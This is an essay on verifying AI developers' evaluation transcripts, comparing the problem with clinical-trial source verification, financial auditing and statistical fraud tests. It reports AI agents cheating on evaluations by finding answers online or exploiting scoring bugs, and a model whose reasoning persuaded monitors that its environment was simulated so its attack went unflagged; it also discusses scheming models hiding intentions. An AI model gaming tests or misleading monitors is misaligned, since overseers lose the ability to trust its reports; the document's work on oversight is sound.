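The wider search found all four known cases, which is reassuring, but four cases are a small test. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search. A scan that starts from signs of internet access will also miss misbehaviour that doesn't involve the internet, such as tampering with a test file.

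A developer can therefore sincerely believe that its transcripts show no misbehaviour when nobody has examined them properly. In the worked case, the claim that none of the 2,000 transcripts shows the misbehaviour may mean only that nothing was flagged, so the evaluator should ask who or what read them, with what instructions, and which files the search covered.

### Using one model to read another

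Random spot checks help little when misbehaviour is rare. If two of the 2,000 transcripts are bad and the evaluator reads 100 at random, it has a 90% chance of missing both, after about 250 hours of reading. CAISI reached the same conclusion about spot checks while looking for cheating in its own agent evaluations, and in late 2025 it recommended using AI models to help read the transcripts.

The cheating was often simple. In some of the cases Kirgis and colleagues cite from CAISI's work, agents found answers to hacking exercises in online blogs or exploited bugs in the scoring. CAISI conceded that some of its instructions had been unclear. For one set of exercises, it had not told the models that they couldn't look up answers online. Human and AI readers need to know the rules to judge whether an agent broke them.

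CAISI deliberately started with reader models that flagged too much. People then checked the flags and tightened the criteria, which is easier than discovering later that the models had missed a whole type of cheating. The reader models had trouble working out from a transcript whether the agent had succeeded, so CAISI told them. They raised fewer false alarms when they had the intended solution, clearer task rules and concrete examples of what to flag and what to ignore. CAISI used several reader models so that their disagreements would expose unclear criteria and one model's occasional mistakes would have less effect.

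CAISI also learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI had been running it with access. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper with the UK's AISI and other evaluators, to which CAISI has since contributed its methods. The joint paper includes case studies that use Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for analyzing transcripts.

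To find the 25 faulty tasks in the airline test, Kirgis and colleagues first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and on which the more capable agents did relatively worse, a sign that the task might be faulty. They then gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt, the log, the agent's answer and the official solution, but not the score, and asked whether the answer should have counted as correct. Finally, they checked each task by hand. Nine tasks had official solutions that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

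The logs also showed that customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy roughly four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two models scored about the same.

This is strong evidence that AI readers can find honest errors, but the setting was favourable because there were only 50 tasks and people could check each one. Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that the AI reader must itself be evaluated, which brings back the problem it is meant to solve. They reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent reader.

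That answers doubts about competence well, but a competent reader can also be persuaded. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and look for sabotage and egregiously reckless behaviour. The monitors caught the other incidents they were tested on but would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring. The biased explanation had misled Anthropic's staff in much the same way in July.

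A model from another developer is a better transcript reader than a copy of the model under test. Copies probably share blind spots, and if the model was deliberately hiding something, a copy might overlook it. But two readers that each miss 20% of bad transcripts will jointly miss 4% only if their errors are independent, and they won't be if the same persuasive reasoning fools both.

Changing what the reader sees may help more. One reader could receive the whole transcript and another only the task rules, commands and results, without the model's reasoning. Anthropic's first experiment gives this some support, since copies of Mythos 5 recognised most of the evidence as real when they saw it without the reasoning that had explained it away. CAISI and Kirgis and colleagues both found that context matters, so the second reader would raise more false alarms and should only supplement the first.

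### Measuring what the reader misses

People can check every transcript an AI reader flags, but the problem is with the transcripts it doesn't flag. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI, which uses AI to monitor its internal coding agents, acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much its monitor misses in open-ended real use.

An evaluator can estimate the reader's miss rate by planting transcripts known to contain the misbehaviour among the others and counting how many the reader flags. If the evaluator plants 59 and the reader flags them all, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the reader misses fewer than 5% of transcripts like them.

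The bound of one run in 670 in the worked case assumes a perfect reader. If the reader catches only 80% of bad transcripts, the bound weakens to about one in 535, and if it catches half, to about one in 335. Even if the reader wrongly flags 2% of the transcripts, people have only 40 to read, which takes about 100 hours instead of 5,000.

Planted transcripts that resemble real ones are difficult to make. If they contain only blatant misbehaviour, the transcript reader will look better at catching misbehaviour than it is. Some should include reassuring reasoning of the kind Mythos 5 produced. Anthropic has published that transcript, so evaluators have at least one real example to work from. They can make others by editing genuine transcripts, but a clumsy edit may stand out, and a capable reader might notice that it is being tested.

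The evaluator should also add the planted cases before any filtering. Anthropic's July search failed because it never reached the January transcript, not because a reader misjudged it. Cases planted only at the reading stage would not have revealed that failure, while cases scattered through the whole log store might have. The evaluator would keep a private list of the planted cases so it could remove them afterwards.

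## Checking records against their source, as clinical trials do

Planted transcripts measure how well a reader finds misbehaviour, but they can't show whether the files match what happened on the developer's machines. Drug regulators have a similar problem, because the company that hopes to sell a drug also pays for its trials, picks the hospitals that run them and analyses the results. Since the 1990s regulators have relied on an international standard, Good Clinical Practice, to settle who keeps trial records and who may check them.

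### Who holds the records in a drug trial

The current version of the standard is E6(R3), from the International Council for Harmonisation, where regulators and drug companies agree on common rules. The consolidated text is in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration released E6(R3) as final guidance in September 2025, according to *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked* (Galio, 2026).

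Under E6(R3), the *sponsor*, usually a drug company, is responsible for the trial and arranges its funding. An *investigator*, usually a doctor, runs the trial at a site such as a hospital, and the site keeps the original records. *Monitors* check the sites' work on the sponsor's behalf. *Regulators* can inspect the sites, the sponsor and its contractors.

The original records, or source records, include patients' notes, laboratory reports and readings from instruments. Staff at the site copy the data the trial needs into a form for the sponsor. In source data verification, a monitor compares the form with the source records. If a nurse wrote a blood pressure of 152 in the notes but typed 125 into the form, the monitor will see the mismatch and ask for a correction. The correction must leave the original entry visible. A computer-generated audit trail shows who changed what and when, and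 nobody is supposed to switch it off.

Many sponsors used to check nearly every record against its source. E6(R3) encourages risk-based monitoring instead. The sponsor decides beforehand which data and procedures matter most for patients' safety and the trial's result, and concentrates its checks on those. Monitors may check a sample and enlarge it if they find problems.

One rule directly relevant to AI evaluations is that the sponsor should not have exclusive control of the data that sites enter, because it could then change the data without detection. Each site controls its own records. The sponsor may change a site's entry only with a good reason, the investigator's prior agreement and a note of the change. Sponsors' contracts with sites must also let regulators see the source records directly.

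In a clinical trial, monitors work for the sponsor and look for faults at the sites. The sites hold separate records and regulators can inspect them, which restrains the sponsor. An AI developer that tests its own model in its own harness is both sponsor and site. An external evaluator who compares the developer's transcripts with its server logs is comparing one set of the developer's records with another.

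### What full verification corrects

On-site monitoring built around source data verification can account for up to 25% of a trial's cost, according to Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues in *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*. They analysed 1,168 completed trials from 53 sponsors, all of which had verified at least 30% of the data on their forms. Sites corrected only 3.7% of the data for any reason after first entering it. Source data verification led to corrections in a median of 1.1% of the data, slightly less than the software's automatic checks did.

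Sheetz and colleagues inferred the cause of many corrections from their timing, so some that followed a monitor's check may have had another cause. Most of the team worked for drug companies, which pay for monitoring, and the rest for Medidata, which sells trial software, so they had some reason to welcome evidence that less checking is enough. But other trials also had low error rates. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* describes a trial in which monitors rechecked 340,532 data fields and found errors in 0.36%.

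Verification was more useful for finding what sites had left out. A median of 7.5% of adverse events (medical problems that patients had during the trial) first appeared in the sponsor's data within a day of a monitor's check, and 11.8% within a week. Sites would have reported some of these anyway, for instance when a laboratory was slow to return results. Still, the pattern makes sense. Anyone looking at the sponsor's data can see that a scheduled blood pressure reading is missing, but an unreported stroke leaves no visible gap because nobody was expecting it, and the same is true of an unreported run in the worked case.

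The organisers of ICON6, a cancer trial, had to verify their data after the fact so that a company could apply to sell the drug. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* reports that this took 594 days of visits to 63 sites over seven months, or about 1.2 days per patient. The sites could no longer find the notes of 12 patients. A separate check of 7,686 key data points found 36 errors, 30 of which concerned the reporting of serious adverse events.

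Corrections rarely change a trial's result. Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues (2012), in *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial*, analysed one trial's data with and without full verification. As Sheetz and colleagues summarise, most of the errors were random copying mistakes that affected the treatment groups alike, and the main conclusions stayed the same. Full verification also missed four patients who should not have been in the trial.

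These figures mainly measure how accurately honest staff copy data. If a doctor invents a reading and writes it in both the notes and the form, the two match, so verification finds nothing wrong. Sheetz and colleagues also collected 1,376 major or critical findings from eight drug companies' internal audits. The definition of a critical finding included fraud, but they did not count fraud separately. They cite earlier work suggesting that central statistical monitoring, which searches the pooled data for sites with unusual numbers, is better at detecting falsification.

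### Fewer checks, and where to make them

If full verification corrects so little, sponsors might check much less without harm. Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues tested this in the ADAMON experiment (*Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, 2017), which randomly assigned 213 sites in 11 academic trials to extensive or risk-adapted monitoring. Under extensive monitoring, monitors verified all the data for every patient. Under risk-adapted monitoring, they visited less often and verified key data for a sample of patients. Independent auditors, who did not know which regime a site had followed, then checked the files of 1,618 patients for major faults.

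The auditors found at least one major fault for 64% of patients at the extensively monitored sites and 59% at the others. After allowing for differences between trials and sites, Brosteanu and colleagues estimated that the two monitoring regimes performed about equally. Extensive monitoring might have reduced the share of patients with a major fault by at most 8.2 percentage points, and it took 2.7 times as many hours on site. Many of the faults came from needlessly complicated trial rules, which more checking would not fix.

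Extensive monitoring did seem to help with omissions. Of the serious adverse events that sites reported late or not at all, 18% were never reported under extensive monitoring, compared with 31% under risk-adapted monitoring. ADAMON did not test dropping the most basic checks. In intermediate-risk trials, the risk-adapted rules still required monitors to confirm that every patient existed and had consented. In low-risk trials, this applied only to patients recruited by the time of the monitor's single site visit. OPTIMON, a French study, set out to make a similar comparison in low- to intermediate-risk research.

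Sponsors can also try to send monitors where problems are likely. Stenning, Cragg and colleagues tested this in the TEMPER study, published as *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (2018). They looked at three cancer trials that used warning signs, such as overdue forms or unanswered queries, to choose which sites to visit. They paired 42 sites that had set off these warnings with 42 similar sites that mostly had not, and sent monitors to both. The monitors found new major or critical faults at 88% of the flagged sites and 81% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Excluding faults in renewing patients' consent widened the gap to 86% against 60%.

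The warning signs were therefore somewhat useful, but most of the sites without them had serious faults too. An evaluator who checks only odd-looking transcripts could likewise miss serious faults in the rest, so part of any sample should be chosen at random.

Of these comparisons, only the START study, nested in an international HIV treatment trial, is known to have included fraud in its outcome. Wyman Engen, Huppler Hullsiek and colleagues (2020), in *A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial*, randomly assigned sites to an annual monitoring visit or none, and all sites also had central monitoring. The outcome combined data alteration and fraud with other deviations, such as consent violations and unreported events, so the overall result can't show how well visits detect fraud.

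| Study | What it compared | What it counted | Was fraud an outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAMON (Brosteanu and colleagues) | Full verification and risk-adapted checks | Patients with a major fault in consent, eligibility, treatment, measurement of outcomes or reporting of serious adverse events | No |
| TEMPER (Stenning and colleagues) | Flagged and unflagged sites | Sites with a new major or critical fault | Not separately |
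| START (Wyman Engen and colleagues) | Annual visits and no visits | Patients with any of several major deviations | Yes, as one part of a combined outcome |

These studies support checking a sample of records instead of all of them when the concern is careless work, but they are weak evidence about deliberate falsification. ADAMON's auditors worked from the sites' own files, so a site that had forged its files convincingly would probably have passed.

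### How many transcripts to check

Suppose someone altered 20 of the 2,000 transcripts in the worked case. The evaluator picks n transcripts at random and checks each against its source. The evaluator misses the alterations only if the sample contains none of the 20 altered transcripts.

If the evaluator checks 277 transcripts, 1,723 remain. The chance that the first altered transcript is among them is 1,723/2,000. If it is, the chance for the second is 1,722/1,999, and so on for all 20:

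1,723/2,000 × 1,722/1,999 × … × 1,704/1,981 ≈ 0.05

A random sample of 277 therefore has a 95% chance of including at least one altered transcript. In general, if k of N transcripts are altered, the chance that a random sample of n misses them all is C(N − k, n) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

| Altered transcripts | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one | Hours to read the sample |
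|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58 | 145 |
| 20 | 277 | about 690 |
| 10 | 517 | about 1,290 |
| 5 | 901 | about 2,250 |
| 2 | 1,553 | about 3,880 |
| 1 | 1,900 | 4,750 |

Sampling is an efficient way to detect widespread tampering, but it is very likely to miss a single forgery. In the worked case, the developer claims that *none* of the runs shows the misbehaviour, and one altered transcript could hide a run that does. If the sample of 277 contains no altered transcripts, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that fewer than 20 transcripts, or 1% of the total, are altered. If the entire batch were trustworthy, the evaluator could put the rate of misbehaviour below about one run in 670, a much tighter limit.

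The calculation also holds only if checking an altered transcript always reveals the alteration. If checking reveals it only half the time, the evaluator needs to sample about 555 transcripts to have the same chance of finding one of the 20. If the developer has altered the source to match, the evaluator will find none of them, even by checking all 2,000 transcripts.

The developer should hand over all the source logs, or at least their hashes, before the evaluator chooses the 277 transcripts to check. Otherwise, a dishonest developer would only have to doctor the logs for the transcripts in that sample that it had altered. The evaluator should then draw the sample using random numbers that the developer can't predict.

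### What counts as the source

Before a clinical trial starts, the investigator has to define the source records and where they are. The source records for an AI evaluation need to be defined in advance too. The transcript is more like the sponsor's form than a source record, because the harness assembles it from other material. The inference server's log, the job scheduler's list and any command history on the machine where the agent worked could all qualify as sources.

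Comparing these records costs far less than visiting hospitals. The 100 million output tokens amount to roughly 400 megabytes of text, which an ordinary computer could match against the server log in minutes. Cost is therefore little reason not to check every record, and the evaluator can save sampling for checks that need human judgement or a lot of computing.

A full comparison would find many accidental errors, such as a harness bug that drops failed commands or a transcript saved under the wrong name. It could also expose edits to stored transcripts by an employee or the model, if whoever made them couldn't also change the server log. But a developer trying to deceive the evaluator could change both records, and a short program could keep them consistent across all 2,000 runs.

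Records outside the developer's control would be better evidence. If the developer rents its computers, the cloud company has its own record of which machines ran and for how long, though that record probably doesn't show what the model wrote. Agents that act on the internet also leave traces on other people's systems, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it published its package on PyPI. But evaluators usually want to prevent such actions, and the better they seal off a dangerous test, the fewer independent traces it leaves.

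One way around this problem, based on the rule against exclusive control, is for the evaluator to hold a copy of the source from the start. It can do this by operating the harness itself or by receiving the server log as the server writes it. The developer could still add false entries to the log during the runs, but it couldn't wait for the results and then rewrite the bad ones. An evaluator who arrives after the runs have finished doesn't have this protection.

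### How auditors use a company's own records

Financial auditors face the same difficulty, since much of what they examine comes from the company under audit. In the United States, they follow AS 1105, a standard set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. When auditors rely on information the company produced, they have to test its accuracy and completeness, or the company's controls over both. They also have to judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for their purpose. The standard generally treats evidence as more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable outside source rather than from within the company, and when auditors obtain it directly rather than indirectly.

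By this standard, the evaluator would still have to test the 2,000 transcripts before using them as audit evidence. Matching them to the scheduler's list would test whether they are complete. To test accuracy, the evaluator would compare their contents with another record, preferably one from outside the company.

To test the controls separately, the evaluator could find out who has permission to edit the log store, then try to change an old transcript from an ordinary engineer's account and see whether the system prevents or records the change. It could also run 20 of its own tasks through the developer's system, keep a copy of the inputs and outputs, and check that the stored transcripts match. If they do, the system probably records runs correctly when nobody interferes. A senior employee with full permissions might still be able to bypass the controls, which auditors call management override.

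Auditors can often get evidence from outside the company. For example, they can ask its bank how much cash it has. An evaluator who wants to check what an unreleased model wrote has no comparable third party to ask.

### Examining the training run

One response is to examine far more of the developer's records than those from the final test. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders examine how a model developed during the later stages of training. Its main concern is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't want and hides its intentions or abilities.

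Apollo argues that a scheming model would evade tests of its final checkpoint if it were good at judging when misbehaviour would go unseen and its developers understood its reasoning too poorly to predict what it would do in other situations. An earlier checkpoint might have schemed more clumsily or openly. Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming would be much easier to detect during training, but thinks it likely enough to justify looking.

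The proposal has three parts, in which an evaluator would see different material:

- *Checkpoint evaluations* test earlier checkpoints as well as the final one. The developer can run the evaluator's tests and return the transcripts, or it can let the evaluator query the checkpoints directly.
- *Data inspections* cover the examples and tasks used in training, the scoring systems, and the model's recorded attempts.
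- *Process reviews* cover the developer's decisions. For each intervention, the developer would document what it had noticed and how it responded, for example by adding training data or returning to an earlier checkpoint.

When the developer runs the checkpoint tests itself, the evaluator has only transcripts from the developer's machines, as in the worked case. Apollo Research considers it strictly more useful for the evaluator to query the checkpoints directly, because the evaluator can then follow up on what it finds.

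A process review resembles a trial's audit trail, except that developers would write the record themselves. Under E6(R3), the computer generates the audit trail as people make changes. Apollo suggests that developers document their decisions and share a log, possibly with redactions, and notes that they have an incentive to play down how often they intervened. An evaluator could check the log against records that the training software creates automatically, such as the dates on which checkpoints and datasets changed. Inventing a consistent history of several months would be harder than editing 20 transcripts.

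Confidentiality limits how far evaluators can check records against their source. Apollo suggests keeping bulky material, such as training data, on machines that the developer controls and restricting how much can leave. For especially sensitive data, the evaluator could write instructions for a grading model, and the developer would run it and send back only the scores. These measures protect trade secrets, but they give the developer control of the machines again, and a score is much harder to check than a transcript. Apollo points out that financial auditors routinely see confidential information. That is a good argument for wider access, though auditors also have to test the information they are shown.

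Apollo intends to carry out such assessments, so it has an interest in developers accepting them. Its argument that they need not delay a release is still plausible, because evaluators could work while training continues. The assessments would also give the evaluator more to compare. If the 2,000 transcripts show no misbehaviour but a checkpoint from two weeks earlier misbehaves in one run in 50, the developer should be able to explain what changed in between.

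### Patients and model runs

The comparison with medicine has a weakness, because a model run in a sealed test may leave no records except the developer's files. In a clinical trial, a monitor or regulator who suspects that a site has invented a patient can look for hospital admissions, letters from other doctors or laboratory records that the sponsor had no part in creating.

That advantage is limited, because proof that a patient exists doesn't prove that her blood pressure was 152 on a particular morning, and nobody can go back to measure it again. Regulators, too, depend on records for individual readings. They have more confidence in those records mainly because the sponsor, the site and the laboratory are often separate organisations, each with its own staff and files.

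Evaluators can also check a transcript by rerunning the model. A clinical trial can't repeat a patient's treatment under the same conditions, because the patient is older and has already had the drug, but running a model doesn't change its weights. An evaluator can therefore rerun the model with the same weights, settings and inputs, including the recorded results of tool calls, and compare the new output with the transcript. The sampling table applies to these reruns too, so repeating 277 runs would give a 95% chance of including at least one of 20 altered transcripts. The developer could have edited the server log to match an altered transcript, but it couldn't do the same to the rerun's output, provided that the evaluator can trust the weights and the machine.

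Repeating a run later requires the developer to keep what it ran. Under a similar provision in E6(R3), the sponsor of a drug trial keeps enough of the product to test it again, at least until the trial has been analysed. The equivalent here would be the checkpoint, the harness and the exact version of the server software. These take up far more space than the transcripts, and a busy company might well delete an intermediate checkpoint within weeks.

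## Statistical tests for fabricated data

If the developer has deleted the checkpoint or refuses to rerun it, the evaluator can still check the numbers in the files for signs that someone made them up. Medical journals and trial sponsors have long done this with trial data.

The tests work because people are bad at imitating chance. Someone inventing blood pressures will usually choose a believable average and avoid wild values. Reproducing how readings vary between patients and from one visit to the next is much harder, as Applied Clinical Trials' *Detecting Fraud in Clinical Trials Using Statistical Data Monitoring* (2025) explains. Staff at CluePoints, which sells software for such tests, wrote the article. Invented data also tend to lack the usual connections between measurements, such as taller patients weighing more. If a scale shows weight to a tenth of a kilogram, each final digit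 should appear in about a tenth of the readings, but people making up numbers favour some digits over others.

### Impossible averages

Nick Brown and James Heathers devised the GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) for psychology papers. The test needs only arithmetic. An average of whole numbers can take only certain values, which depend on how many numbers were averaged.

Suppose a developer reports that a model solved 73.3% of 40 tasks, with one attempt at each. Solving 29 tasks would give 72.5% and solving 30 would give 75%, so the reported score is impossible. Only 41 of the 1,001 percentages from 0 to 100 with one decimal place are possible on this benchmark, so a figure picked at random would be impossible about 96% of the time.

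There may be an innocent explanation. If the model had three attempts at each of the 40 tasks, 88 successes in 120 attempts would give 73.3%. So would 22 successes in 30 tasks, in which case the developer left out ten tasks. GRIM can't show which of these happened, but because of it the evaluator knows to ask the developer how many attempts or tasks the percentage is based on.

The test loses its power as the number of runs grows. With 2,000 runs, possible scores are only 0.05 percentage points apart, so every percentage with one decimal place is possible. The developer in the worked case claims a rate of 0%, which passes with any number of runs. Invented individual results also pass if the forger averages them correctly.

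### Groups that are too alike

John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist and journal editor, developed a test for randomised trials. Chance decides which patients get the treatment, so before treatment the groups should differ only by chance. The test has three steps:

1. For each measurement taken before treatment, such as age or height, calculate a p-value from the groups' averages, spreads and sizes. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the reported one.
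2. Convert each p-value into a z-score, its position on a standard bell curve.
3. Add the z-scores, divide by the square root of how many there are, and convert the result back into a single probability for the trial.

Suppose five measurements have p-values of 0.95, 0.97, 0.92, 0.98 and 0.96. The groups are very similar on each, though none of the five is remarkable alone. The z-scores are 1.64, 1.88, 1.41, 2.05 and 1.75, which add up to 8.73. Dividing by √5 gives a combined z-score of 3.9. If the measurements are independent, groups this similar would occur by chance in about one trial in 21,000. A forger who expects random groups to be similar can produce this pattern by writing nearly the same average for both.

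Groups can also be too different, which may mean that allocation was not random or that someone made a mistake. One common error is confusing the standard deviation, which measures how much patients vary, with the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average. With 100 patients in a group, the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation. If a paper labels the standard error as the standard deviation, an ordinary difference between groups can look enormous.

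Carlisle's 2012 analysis of one researcher's trials prompted an investigation that ended in 172 retractions, according to *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* (Klang and Olsson, 2026). Carlisle later applied the method to 5,087 trials from eight journals in *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017). If all the trials had been properly randomised and reported, about 10% should have fallen in the most extreme tenth of results, with groups either too similar or too different. The actual share was 15.2% among unretracted trials and 43% among the 72 retracted trials.

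At a much stricter threshold of one in 10,000, the survey flagged 82 of the 5,015 unretracted trials, though chance alone would have produced about one. But it flagged only eight of the 72 retracted ones, seven of them by Yoshitaka Fujii and his colleagues. Some of the other 64 may have had sound data, since journals also retract trials for reasons such as missing ethical approval. Even so, a trial that passes this test could easily be fraudulent.

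### Objections to the survey

Critics' most important objection was that the method treats measurements as independent. If chance puts taller patients in one group, that group will probably weigh more too, and the method will count the same chance difference twice. Klang and Olsson tested how much this matters on 568 trials from all fields of medicine. With the usual assumption of independence, 26.2% of the trials were in the extreme tenth. When they assumed a correlation of 0.4 between every pair of measurements in a trial, this fell to 17.1%, and at 0.8 it was 9.2%, slightly below the 10% expected by chance.

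A correlation of 0.8 between all measurements is unrealistic, as Klang and Olsson point out, so correlation probably doesn't explain the whole excess. But a correlation of 0.4 was enough to remove the excess of trials whose groups were too similar, the pattern one would expect from a careless forger. The remaining excess consisted of trials whose groups were too different.

Critics also suspected that extreme results could come from reporting errors, rounding or stratified randomisation, in which researchers deliberately balance the groups on a few characteristics. In Klang and Olsson's sample, confusion between standard deviations and standard errors could account for 32 of the 149 extreme trials, but neither stratification nor the number of decimal places had a statistically significant effect.

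The method can also go wrong when people extend it to yes-or-no characteristics, such as whether a patient smokes. *Testing baseline tables in trials for signs of fraud* simulated 20 such characteristics in two groups of 100 patients with no real difference between them. The method still produced too many false alarms, because p-values for small counts are not spread evenly between 0 and 1. Carlisle's survey used only continuous measurements.

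These tests can also harm honest researchers by publicly associating them with fraud. Carlisle's 2017 survey listed error, correlation, stratification and poor methods alongside fraud as possible causes of suspect results. The journal *Anaesthesia*, which screens every randomised trial submitted to it, told critics in a letter from Klein, Yentis and Clyburn (2018) that it had never rejected a paper on the screening result alone. It asked researchers for their original data, and many of the flagged papers turned out to contain mistakes rather than deception. Journals have since retracted at least ten of the 90 trials that Carlisle's survey found suspect and corrected six, according to Scientific American's *How a Data Detective Exposed Suspicious Medical Trials*.

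That is a reasonable defence of the method as a screen. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, a reanalysis of trials in spine surgery, adds that passing the test is no better evidence of honesty than failing it is of fraud, because only an investigation can establish why data look wrong.

An AI evaluation has no patients to randomise, so the method works only if the evaluator arranges something similar, which it could do by randomly splitting the runs of each task into two equal batches before they start. The average number of tokens and tool calls in the two batches should then differ only by chance. A developer that made up summary figures for both batches might make them too similar, but the test would not catch one that cheated using real runs.

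### What individual patient data revealed

The journal *Anaesthesia* asked authors for the spreadsheets behind their summaries. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) examined all 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. He found false data in 73 (14%) and classed 43 (8%) as "zombie" trials, which he judged so badly flawed that a journal would have had to retract them.

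| | Trials | False data found | Judged "zombie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With individual patient data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without individual patient data | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

The gap between 44% and 2% overstates the value of the spreadsheets, because the journal did not request them at random. At first, Carlisle asked for them only when something looked suspicious. From early 2019, the journal routinely asked authors in seven countries that submitted many trials, including China, Egypt, India and Japan. A comparison over time is fairer. Before the change, he saw spreadsheets for 5% of trials and found false data in 4%. Afterwards, he saw them for 65% and found false data in 29%. Authors are unlikely to have become seven times as dishonest within a year, so the increase probably came largely from better detection.

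His own baseline test, at a threshold of one in 100, would have missed 61 of the 73 trials with false data. A typical paper gave him about ten averages to test, while the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells.

He coloured cells that had the same value, looked for sequences that recurred further down a column, counted final digits and sorted the rows in different ways. One spreadsheet of 536 rows and 91 columns looked normal until he sorted it by age, height and weight, which exposed copied blocks. He spent more than 24 hours on it, after the journal had published the trial. In another case he noticed repeated sequences only at the paper's fourth revision, and the authors said that a medical student had made up the data. Three trials from the same authors shared some patients, with details such as age or weight changed, but he saw this only when he compared the three spreadsheets.

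Summaries were occasionally enough to test for fabrication. One paper without a spreadsheet reported 32 rates, and the number of patients in each was even. If odd and even numbers were equally likely and the rates were independent, the chance of this would be about one in four billion.

Carlisle acknowledges that he alone decided which trials counted as false or as zombies, and that he was readier to condemn authors who had submitted bad trials before, which could have magnified any bias against certain countries. "False" also covered honest mistakes. The journal published two of the trials after their authors corrected what seemed to be minor, unintentional errors. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* therefore overstates the result when it describes the 26% as entirely fabricated, since a trial could also be a zombie through incompetence.

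In an AI evaluation, the benchmark score corresponds to a paper's summary statistics, and the transcripts correspond to its raw data. A score such as "0 of 2,000" gives an evaluator almost nothing to test, but transcripts with timestamps, token counts and error messages can be checked for thousands of patterns, including some that the developer didn't think of. The evaluator should also keep the files from earlier assessments, because copied material may only be visible when two sets are compared.

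### Comparing one site with the others

Carlisle's baseline test needs only one trial, while central statistical monitoring needs that trial to have many sites because it compares each site with the rest. Drug regulators in the United States and Europe recommend this monitoring, according to *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management*.

de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, tried it on a stroke-prevention trial from the 1990s with a known fraud. One of the 60 centres had enrolled 438 patients, most of whom were real but had never received the trial drugs. The analysts did not know which centre it was or what it had done.

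The software ran 838 tests on each centre, comparing its averages, spreads, missing values, visit dates and correlations with those of the other centres. The tests allowed for ordinary differences between hospitals. The software combined each centre's p-values into one inconsistency score, giving less weight to tests that largely repeated one another. A score of 1.3 corresponds to a probability of 5%, and each additional point corresponds to a probability ten times lower.

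Five centres scored above 1.3, and the fraudulent one had the second-highest score, 4.14. Its pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results varied too little, its patients' adherence to their medication was unusually high, and it had reported no minor side effects. The centre with the highest score, 5.0, stood out only because its patients were older and sicker than those elsewhere.

When de Viron and colleagues repeated the analysis on earlier versions of the database, the fraudulent centre first stood out in May 1991, with about a quarter of its data in. The trial's organisers began a detailed statistical check of the centre in June 1992 and confirmed the fraud a year later. This comparison somewhat overstates the software's advantage, because the software analysed data that people had since cleaned. Most of the team also worked for CluePoints. A 5% threshold applied to 59 honest centres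 should flag about three by chance, so the three lowest-scoring centres may have had nothing wrong with them.

*Using statistical techniques to detect fraud* (O'Kelly, 2004) describes an experiment that measured how often statistical tests catch fabricated data. Three doctors invented depression scores for three sites, which were hidden among 18 genuine sites. A statistician looking for odd averages and correlations found one of the three and wrongly accused one genuine site.

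Pogue, Devereaux and colleagues (2013), in *Central statistical monitoring*, built five risk scores from a heart trial in which nine of 109 centres had fabricated data. The scores separated the nine from the rest very well, but they measured this on the same data. A second trial contained no fabrication, so they could use it only to test for false alarms.

In the largest test with planted data, lung specialists invented records for 43 patients at seven of a trial's 178 sites. A team of statisticians and clinicians then tried to identify those sites. In the full trial, they flagged six of the seven, but they also flagged 39 genuine sites. In the smallest version of the trial, they caught only three.

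| Test | Fabricating sites found | Other sites flagged |
|---|---|---|
| O'Kelly | 1 of 3 | 1 of 18 |
| Pogue and colleagues | More than 80%, on the data used to build the scores | 2 of 180, in a separate trial |
| Planted lung data, full trial | 6 of 7 | 39 of 171 |
| de Viron and colleagues | 1 of 1 | 4 of 59 |

The figures for Pogue and colleagues come from *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* (2021), in which Cragg, Hurley and colleagues reviewed 30 reports on ways to choose which sites to check. They concluded that no method had yet classified sites reliably enough to justify wider use. Many of the reports never established whether a flagged site had a problem, and almost none contained much information about the sites they had cleared.

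An evaluator judging one developer may have no other sites to compare it with. It could compare tasks, machines or days within the 2,000 runs, which would help if someone had tampered with a few runs, but not if the developer had fabricated the whole batch in the same way, because all the parts would look alike. De Viron and colleagues warn that their method for trials may fail for the same reason once more than about 20% of the data are affected. The best comparison would be with runs the evaluator had made itself, using the same model and harness.

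### When most alarms are false

When fraud is rare, even a good test flags mostly honest people. *TRACT checklist* cites an estimate that about 2% of researchers have been involved in misconduct. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 trial sites fabricate data. A test that performs as well as the one in the full lung trial, catching six in seven fabricating sites and flagging 23% of honest ones, will flag about 17 fabricating sites and 223 honest ones, so 93% of the flagged sites will be honest.

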